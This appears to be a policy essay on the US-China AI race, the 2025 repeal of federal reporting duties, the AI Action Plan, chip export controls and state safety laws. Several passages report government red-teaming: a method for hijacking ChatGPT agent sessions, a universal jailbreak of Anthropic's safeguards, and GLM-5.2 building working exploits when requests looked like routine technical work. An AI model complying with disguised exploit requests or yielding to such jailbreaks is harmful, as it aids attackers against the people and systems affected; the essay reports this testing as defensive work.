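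In October the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis moved 60% of its index's weight to private test sets or hidden answers. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reported that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The new index also gave more weight to practical, multi-step tasks, so hiding questions and answers may not explain the whole change. American companies also train for tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes it as common across the industry for labs to buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind.

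A gap measured in months can also understate the difference in ability just after a jump at the frontier. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. Three months later, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found it still far behind. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts at writing exploits, whereas the leading American models did so in 20 on average. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models had done so in six or seven.

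The lead may have widened since. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). That is a forecast, and the article treats Barry's result on hacking as if it measured general ability.

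On the most reasonable reading of the estimates, American models are released roughly four to eight months before comparable Chinese models. Because the estimates count from release, a government review that delayed an American model by two months would shorten the measured lead by two months.

### What a safety rule does to a lead of seven months

If a rule delayed every American release by one month, the average public lead would fall from seven months to six and stay there, because the delays would not accumulate. The technical lead would remain seven months if the company could keep training its next model during the review.

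A rule that slows research itself is more serious. If American progress became 10% slower and China kept its own pace, the lead would shrink by about 1.2 months a year and disappear in just under six years. A reporting requirement like Biden's would not shorten the lead. A rule that made companies guard their model weights better could lengthen it by making the weights harder to steal.

Opponents of regulation can fairly answer that rules accumulate, and that nobody knows which month will matter. If AI research is about to speed up sharply, a month in 2027 could matter far more than a month in 2024. But this argument holds only if the strongest form of the first claim, about a decisive advantage, is true.

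### What China aims at, and what it requires of its own developers

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how it would respond to an American slowdown. China's published policy is mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for reaching AGI.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, finds little evidence that the Chinese state is racing towards superintelligence in the way that American companies and commentators describe. He worries that this story could start a race, since each side would take the other's response as proof that the race was real. In an earlier paper with Stephen Cave, he argued that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners even if no one was racing.

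Statements from Chinese companies are evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. A government that wants AI throughout its economy also has good reason to help such companies, so a policy of adoption doesn't rule out a later push to develop frontier AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is stronger as an objection to treating the race as a fact than as a prediction of what Beijing will do.

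China also regulates its developers, in some ways more heavily than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before release if the service can influence public opinion. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. American federal law has never required an equivalent assessment. China's assessment does not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so it mainly constrains release rather than training.

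These rules focus heavily on political content and social stability. A government safety framework from September 2025 discusses the loss of human control over AI, but it is only guidance. CAISI's tests of Chinese models suggest that the rules do less about the dangers that worry US officials. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to build working exploits when the task looked like ordinary technical work. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese ones.

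China has shown that it will slow its companies' releases for its own reasons, but not that it would do so to match American caution. American caution might still slow Chinese progress if Chinese developers rely on distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Many in the industry believe they do, though several of the companies deny it. Weaker American models would then give them less to learn from, but the effect would be smaller if most of their progress comes from their own work.

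### Public opinion

American voters seem to put safety ahead of speed. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

This is evidence about how people see the trade-off when a pollster describes it evenly, but it does not measure the effect of the race framing. To measure that, a researcher would have to give one group an argument about China and another group none, then ask both the same question about regulation. People may also answer differently when a named rival, a particular rule and a disadvantage to themselves are involved.

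### The case for competing with more security and testing

The best defence of the race framing is that whoever leads decides how the most dangerous models are released. This argument does not oppose safety rules in general. American developers keep their most dangerous models closed, so they can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. Nobody can recall GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and anyone who runs it privately can remove its safeguards. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to repair their systems, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become freely available. It estimates this gap at four to seven months.

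A country that takes the race with China seriously would want strict security for model weights, because a stolen model ends the lead at once. It would also want defences against distillation, and tests before release, since a lead helps defenders only if they know what the coming models can do. Amodei takes a similar position and wants the lead to be as large as possible so that there is room to slow down. The 2021 commission also thought the United States could compete and test more at the same time.

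The timing of a Chinese release can still make restraint politically hard. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the Commerce Department suspended foreign access to Anthropic's two models in June 2026. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that people in Silicon Valley were praising the Chinese model while officials argued over how Anthropic could release its models. In CAISI's tests a few weeks later, GLM-5.2 was much worse at building exploits than models Anthropic and OpenAI had already released.

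Qian thinks that measurements like these rarely settle anything, because people then worry about some other Chinese advantage. She argues that although China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, power cannot replace the advanced chips it lacks. She adds that some prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 still were in 2025.

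Her sharpest objection is to the plan to get further ahead first and slow down later. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Defenders of the plan could answer the objection by naming a figure, such as nine months on CAISI's scale, and the safety measures they would accept once the United States reached it.

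## 2025: repeal of the reporting duties and the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump ended the Biden-era requirement that developers report their training runs, computing clusters and red-team results to the Commerce Department. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he revoked 78 orders and memoranda from the Biden years, including Executive Order 14110, which had imposed the requirement. His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, and did not mention AI.

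Other parts of Biden's policy outlasted the order. The voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place. Trump also did not revoke the October 2024 national security memorandum that day, but he gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's memoranda to rescind. Some of the memorandum's deadlines fell under the new administration. RAND's *The White House's Big Vision of AI Safety* (2024) explains that agencies had 210 days, until late May 2025, to plan classified tests of whether models could help people make chemical and biological weapons. Biden's January 2025 order on building AI data centres remained in force until 23 July, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

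Three days after the repeal, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which makes it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered that policy. They also had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI and 180 days to write an action plan, but the order placed no duties on developers.

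Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments at the AI summit in Paris on 11 February. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, though he acknowledged that some safety concerns remained. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Developers could reasonably conclude from the speech that no new federal safety rule was coming, but it did not change their legal duties.

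In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission. According to the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign adversaries' models for back doors and argue against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The statement doesn't mention loss of human control or a model's ability to copy itself, both of which Biden's order had covered.

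The institute's work changed less than its new name suggested, because it had already been testing models for hacking and biological dangers in 2024. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

### The AI Action Plan

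The administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, reproduces the plan's introduction, which opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Trump issued three executive orders the same day, on "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI technology (Partnership on AI, *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*).

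The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies and contains no request that developers delay a release or obtain a licence (text in the AGORA database, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). It leaves the choice between open and closed models "fundamentally up to the developer". The administration departed from this approach in 2026, when it began to intervene in releases. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the administration's handling of security vulnerabilities had "veered from" the plan.

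The administration used international competition to justify testing as well as deregulation. It argued that because American models lead, the dangers in them are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have. It also wanted to better understand how models work so that the military could rely on them.

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counted 103 recommendations in the plan. By 27 August 2026, the administration had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and was working on nine. The institute could not verify the other 33 from public records. Most of the evidence was guidance, requests for information and programme announcements, so the count measures agencies' activity better than it measures results.

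**Evaluation.** The plan directed CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and to examine Chinese models for security flaws and censorship. CAISI tested both American and Chinese models, but the Wilson Center could not tell how agencies used the published findings. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, though the GLM-5.2 report came out the following month. The plan also urged CAISI and other agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, but in April 2026 the White House asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started.

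Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a particular output. The plan called for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability, on controlling AI systems and on making them resistant to attack. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, thought that each of the plan's interpretability recommendations would probably help make frontier AI more secure. DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier companies in January 2026 (DARPA, 2026). On 1 June it announced the programme, with 15 research challenges for university teams (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026). GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 institutions in the programme's research forum but no active projects or published results. Developers may eventually use what the universities find, but they are not required to.

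A model's advice on making a pathogen is less dangerous if the user cannot buy the DNA. A 2024 framework therefore required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that attested to screening their orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the July plan added that they should enforce screening instead of relying on suppliers' word. Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the White House science office in June 2026 that, more than 400 days after the order, it was unclear whether a new framework existed. By late August, the Wilson Center had found neither a new framework nor the system that the plan proposed for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

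Experts disagree on whether the old requirements still apply. The Wilson Center treats them as in force, while *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) concludes that Trump's May 2025 order countermanded them. On its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the federal agency ASPR promises only an update once the new framework is available. These rules apply to laboratories and their suppliers rather than to AI developers, but executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined researchers in June 2026 in an open letter supporting mandatory screening.

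**Security of model weights.** None of the plan's recommendations mentions model weights. Under the closest one, defence, intelligence and other agencies would help developers protect "AI innovations" from hackers and insiders. The plan also calls for security standards for data centres that military and intelligence agencies use. NIST has since drafted a study of the threats to AI data centres, with basic recommendations that developers do not have to follow.

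This gap is strange in a plan about winning the AI race, because a theft of model weights could erase much of the US lead. Biden's order had at least required companies to report how they protected their weights. After the repeal, officials had to rely on what the companies chose to tell them.

In September 2025, the White House science office asked the public which federal rules hindered AI. The AI Action Plan also told the FTC to review investigations and orders that burdened AI innovation, and in December the commission set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. Neither the White House request nor the Rytr decision removed a safety duty from a frontier developer, because the main federal duty had already ended in January. The plan's recommendations on state laws could have mattered more to these companies, but their effect depended on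 later fights in Congress and the courts.

The administration also added a requirement of its own through its order on "woke AI", which required agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) covers the budget office's December 2025 guidance on applying the order. A developer could meet part of the neutrality standard by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions and test results, so the order did not necessarily require a different model.

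**Infrastructure.** Two data-centre projects entered a faster federal permitting process, and the Energy Department chose four federal sites for new ones. As of August 2026, the Wilson Center had found no data centre completed, no power delivered and no measurable cut in permitting time that it could attribute to the plan. These measures could eventually speed up training far more than ending a reporting duty, because industry leaders have repeatedly named energy as a bottleneck. Under the plan, the Defense Department would also seek agreements for priority access to computing power in a national emergency, which might interrupt a developer's training run.

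### Did the frontier speed up after the repeal?

In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". If the reporting duties had held developers back, the best models should have improved faster once the duties ended. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index allows a rough test of this.

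| Period | Best score at start | Best score at end | Length | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April to 17 December 2024 | 127.6 | 142.7 | 252 days | About 22 points a year |
| 17 December 2024 to 5 February 2026 | 142.7 | 155.9 | 415 days | About 12 points a year |

The reporting duties applied throughout the first period but only for the first five weeks of the second. If the earlier pace had continued, the best model would have scored about 168 in February 2026. These figures are no evidence that the repeal sped up progress. The word "paralyze" is also hard to defend, because frontier models were improving quickly while the order was in force.

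Concluding that the repeal slowed developers down would be just as wrong, because the result depends heavily on the middle date, when OpenAI released the full version of o1 to developers. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and this new method brought large gains on mathematics, science and programming tests. The gains came at the end of the first period, so they raised its pace and gave the second period a high starting point. If o1 had scored three points lower, the two paces would have been about 18 and 14, and most of the difference would have disappeared.

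The index also dates models by their release, although companies trained some of the early 2025 models while the order still applied. Developers were buying more chips and spending more on the new training methods in both periods, and the index provides no way to separate those effects from the effect of the repeal. A better test would compare companies that had to report with similar companies that did not, but outsiders cannot easily run it because BIS kept the reports confidential and very few companies were near the threshold.

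Even a much better test would probably show little effect on speed, because the order required only reports, which took little staff time and did not delay training or releases.

### What developers did with their safeguards

The repeal could still have changed how carefully companies worked, and some did become slower to document their models. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, a report on the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later.

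This is weak evidence that the repeal made companies less open. Biden's order had required confidential reports to the government, not public ones, and OpenAI had taken almost three months to publish a card for GPT-4o in 2024, while the order was in force. Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, but that promise was voluntary under both presidents, and xAI had never made it. A president who opposed safety rules may have made delays less embarrassing, but competition to release models quickly would also explain them.

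OpenAI added a clause about this competition to its safety framework on 15 April 2025. The clause allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Those conditions are real, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. Biden's order did not require any particular safeguards, so it would not have prevented the clause. A federal minimum standard for all American developers would have made the clause less necessary.

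Anthropic tightened its safeguards the following month because it could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released the model on 22 May, it added classifiers, separate models that detect and block dangerous exchanges about such weapons. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, so that a thief would need longer to copy them. No federal rule required these costly measures. About a week before the release, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard it was about to apply so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

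OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. The company applied its safeguards for high biological risk even though it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies added protections within six months of the repeal, based on their own tests and policies.

Both companies also continued their voluntary work with CAISI. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent. An attacker who combined them with a method for hijacking the agent could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that CAISI and its British counterpart had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of requests. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards instead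 of patching the one flaw.

These accounts come from the companies, which had an interest in showing that they cooperated well with the government. They are still better evidence of federal influence than the dates of model cards, because they connect a specific government test to a specific product change.

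## Chip sales to China, 2025 to 2026

While the Trump administration was removing requirements on American developers so that they could stay ahead of China, it had to decide whether Nvidia and AMD could sell China the chips that developers use to train models. It restricted those sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December agreed to sales of a much more powerful chip. In November 2026 it moved back towards restricting sales, and by early December Congress was close to restricting them further.

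### How the controls work

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences to export advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. BIS also restricted equipment for making such chips, and revised the equipment limits a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

BIS grades chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,980 × 8, or 15,800. When BIS tightened the limits in late 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The H100 is 3.3 to 6.7 times faster than the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize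 decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025).

Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so the controls depend on a rule that extends American export law to foreign products made with American technology. By late 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated (The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)).

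The export controls directly limit Chinese developers. American developers can install as many chips in the United States as they can buy, and chips may be easier to buy when Nvidia cannot sell to China. The controls affect American companies mainly when they want to build data centres in a restricted country or rent computing power to Chinese customers.

### The diffusion rule

A week before Biden left office, BIS tried to extend the licence requirement to the whole world. Its "diffusion rule" of 13 January 2025 let close allies buy chips freely and most other countries buy up to a cap, while China and other arms-embargoed countries remained largely shut out. A big American cloud company could get a single authorisation to build data centres abroad if it kept at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that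 group (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025)).

The rule also created the first export control on the weights of AI models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that it applied only to closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting duty. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad unless an exception applied. BIS would normally have approved exports to 18 allies and refused them elsewhere. American developers could still have served foreign customers from data centres at home, because people who query a model do not receive its weights. But the control would have limited where a company could run its best model.

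Companies had until 15 May 2025 to meet most of the requirements. On 13 May BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. It did not formally do so for another 18 months, but declined to enforce the rule in the meantime. The rule may have made some companies reconsider plans to build abroad for four months, but it did not delay any known release. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told Congress that the rule wasn't "worth replacing" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*).

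### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the administration went beyond Biden's limits by requiring licences for the H20 and for AMD's similar MI308. It told Nvidia that the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future" (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025)). The ban lasted three months. In August the White House announced that the two companies could sell these chips to China if they gave the government 15% of the revenue (the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025)).

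A payment to the Treasury does not keep a chip out of a supercomputer, so officials had decided either that the danger was smaller than they said in April or that other things mattered more. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), current and former officials said that export controls had become secondary to trade negotiations, and some blamed the loss of technical staff at the National Security Council and elsewhere. In November 2025 the administration suspended for one year a rule extending its trade blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes this as an exchange for China's suspension of its own controls on rare earths.

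On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful line of chips, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has about the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory. Trump argued that the sales would keep American chipmakers ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, and said the government would collect 25% (Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025)).

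BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such licences, and it now reviewed each application on its merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set several conditions:

- The chip's TPP had to be below 21,000, which excluded Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation.
- Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, or delay any American order.
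- An independent American laboratory had to test samples in the United States.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

Trump had also imposed a 25% duty on chips of this class that were made abroad and passed through the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The testing requirement brought Taiwanese-made chips into the country, where the government could collect the duty.

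Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported these figures from licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips and Alibaba for 75,000. Both are on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military.

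Those are large numbers for AI training. If Tencent's chips were all H200s and ran at 40% of their top speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 19 days. But none of the 879,000 had shipped by 11 May (Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). In July Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, and by November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them. The chipmakers faced another obstacle because they needed import licences from Beijing as well as American licences (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025)).

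### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers could train models on chips in other countries instead of importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips as Chinese companies rented computing power there. In October 2023 BIS had banned exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not said whether renting counted. American cloud companies also rented computing power to Chinese customers. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google.

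On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim rule, effective three days later, to stop large-scale renting of computing power. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, and that data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS maintains that its 2023 wording already prohibited such arrangements.

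The threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). Running at 40% of their top speed, 750 of these chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A Chinese company could use them to repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) in about five months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. The threshold BIS chose therefore allows ordinary commercial use and the training of smaller models but restricts frontier training, unless a company can split the work among data centres that do not appear to be linked. Officials can still approve larger arrangements case by case.

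Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments every month, so American developers can keep building there. Cloud companies that rent to Chinese customers abroad face a more serious restriction. The rule also finally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

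### Megaspeed and the defence bill

On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China calls the accusation groundless. The US government had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, sent chips to China.

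Commerce had not added any company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, since October 2025. According to AsiaOne, it had held off listing more than 100 companies that officials considered security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. After the report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that Megaspeed was still not on the list. Commerce added it and six other companies on 23 November (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

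Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, argued that Megaspeed's listing would have almost no effect because Commerce had left out a designation that extends it to chips made in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate rule already covers the most advanced chips wherever they are made. Commerce will now refuse Megaspeed's applications for those chips by default, so the listing probably matters for them.

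The scandal had less to do with the November rule on renting. Kessler had promised further action on chips in July, and lawyers had long expected a rule. The scandal may have hastened it, but it more clearly affected enforcement and Congress. Two House committees questioned Huang on 1 December, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him two days later. House Democrats also began investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions.

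Congress had tried a year earlier to make chipmakers serve American buyers first through the GAIN AI Act, but Nvidia and the White House got it removed from the 2025 defence bill. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2, over the objections of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser. That version would have let Congress block individual licences by joint resolution (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)), but a president can veto a joint resolution.

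The administration later helped to shape the bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added provisions on overseas data centres, without endorsing the bill. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three measures into the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what each would do:

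- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling China certain chipmaking equipment, and have the administration impose the controls itself if they refused.

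Leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the bill. The defence bill reliably passes, so the measures had a good chance of becoming law. But they would not necessarily end H200 sales. A June draft from the House Rules Committee (2026) used a TPP of 21,000 or more as one test for a restricted chip, the same threshold Commerce had set in January. For Blackwell chips, the ban would turn a policy Trump already supports into law.

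On 30 November, before the bill passed, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to use software that reports where its chips are. An industry group to which Nvidia belongs had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

### Denying chips or keeping China dependent on them

Supporters of chip controls and supporters of chip sales both claim their policy helps the United States beat China in AI. Supporters of controls argue that AI progress depends on computing power, that China cannot make enough good chips itself, and that the United States can stop it from getting them elsewhere. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that "aggregate computing power" would continue to drive progress (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*).

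Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies will buy American chips if they can, taking money and customers away from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Huang has argued that the restrictions have not slowed Chinese AI and mainly help Huawei. The administration added that the chips on offer were generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

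Production figures support denying China these chips. In July 2025 Moolenaar estimated that Huawei's manufacturer would make only 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. His estimate is rough and dated, because he was arguing for controls and assumed that Chinese output had not grown since 2024. But even if Huawei made three times as many, the 879,000 chips that Commerce approved would still be more than it produced in a year. The H200 should therefore be compared with what China can make in quantity rather than with Nvidia's newest product, since it can be a generation old and still be the best chip a Chinese developer can get.

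Denying China chips works less well in practice. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them (The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* (2026)). Smuggling and renting help to explain how Chinese developers stayed within about four to eight months of American ones despite four years of controls, so that gap is a poor measure of what stricter enforcement could achieve. Smuggling is also evidence that Chinese chips are not yet good or plentiful enough, because companies would otherwise have little reason to take the risk.

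The theory that sales create dependence has barely been tested, because so few H200s reached China. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers attracted money. Shares in Moore Threads, which designs AI chips, rose about 500% when it listed in Shanghai in December 2025, and shares in its rival Cambricon had risen 144% in a year. Washington had allowed H20 sales again since July, and Beijing wants a domestic industry regardless of what Nvidia can sell, which weakens any argument by supporters of sales that American restrictions created this boom.

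Washington's reversals also undermined the argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American technology. A Chinese company that lost access to the H20 in April and regained it in July had good reason to buy American chips while it could and also invest in Chinese ones. Doing both gives China the extra computing power without lasting dependence. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment, such as those in the MATCH Act, fit both theories better, since they slow China's chip industry whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell there.

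### What this implies about light rules at home

The administration had called Biden's AI policy paralysing, although the reporting duties took developers little staff time. If the American lead was so fragile that even these duties threatened it, approving the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies was a much larger risk.

Officials could point to the dependence theory, and they did withhold Blackwell chips throughout. But that theory does not explain why they made approval depend on a share of the revenue or traded away a blacklist rule for rare earths. The record suggests that the government treated competition with China as one aim among several, and sometimes ranked it below export income and calm relations with Beijing. This weakens the claim that the race left no room for modest safety duties, because the same officials made room for other goals that plausibly reduced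 the US lead more than such duties would have. It does not show that the United States can safely ignore China.

Senators at Huang's hearing used the language of a race to demand stricter regulation of an American company. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that Scott opened by saying "losing this race is not an option" and then demanded an end to smuggling and remote access. The rules that followed from this argument applied to companies that sell or rent out chips, and did not require OpenAI, Anthropic or any other American developer to test a model or delay a release.

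## What state and European safety laws changed in developers' conduct

Since 2025, binding safety rules for frontier developers have come mainly from California and the European Union. These rules are a better test of whether law changes developers' conduct than Biden's reporting duty was, because they require companies to publish much of what they previously reported in confidence or not at all. Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override such state laws.

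### What California requires

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have made the largest developers hire outside safety auditors and build a way to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose work became the basis of a milder bill, SB 53, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

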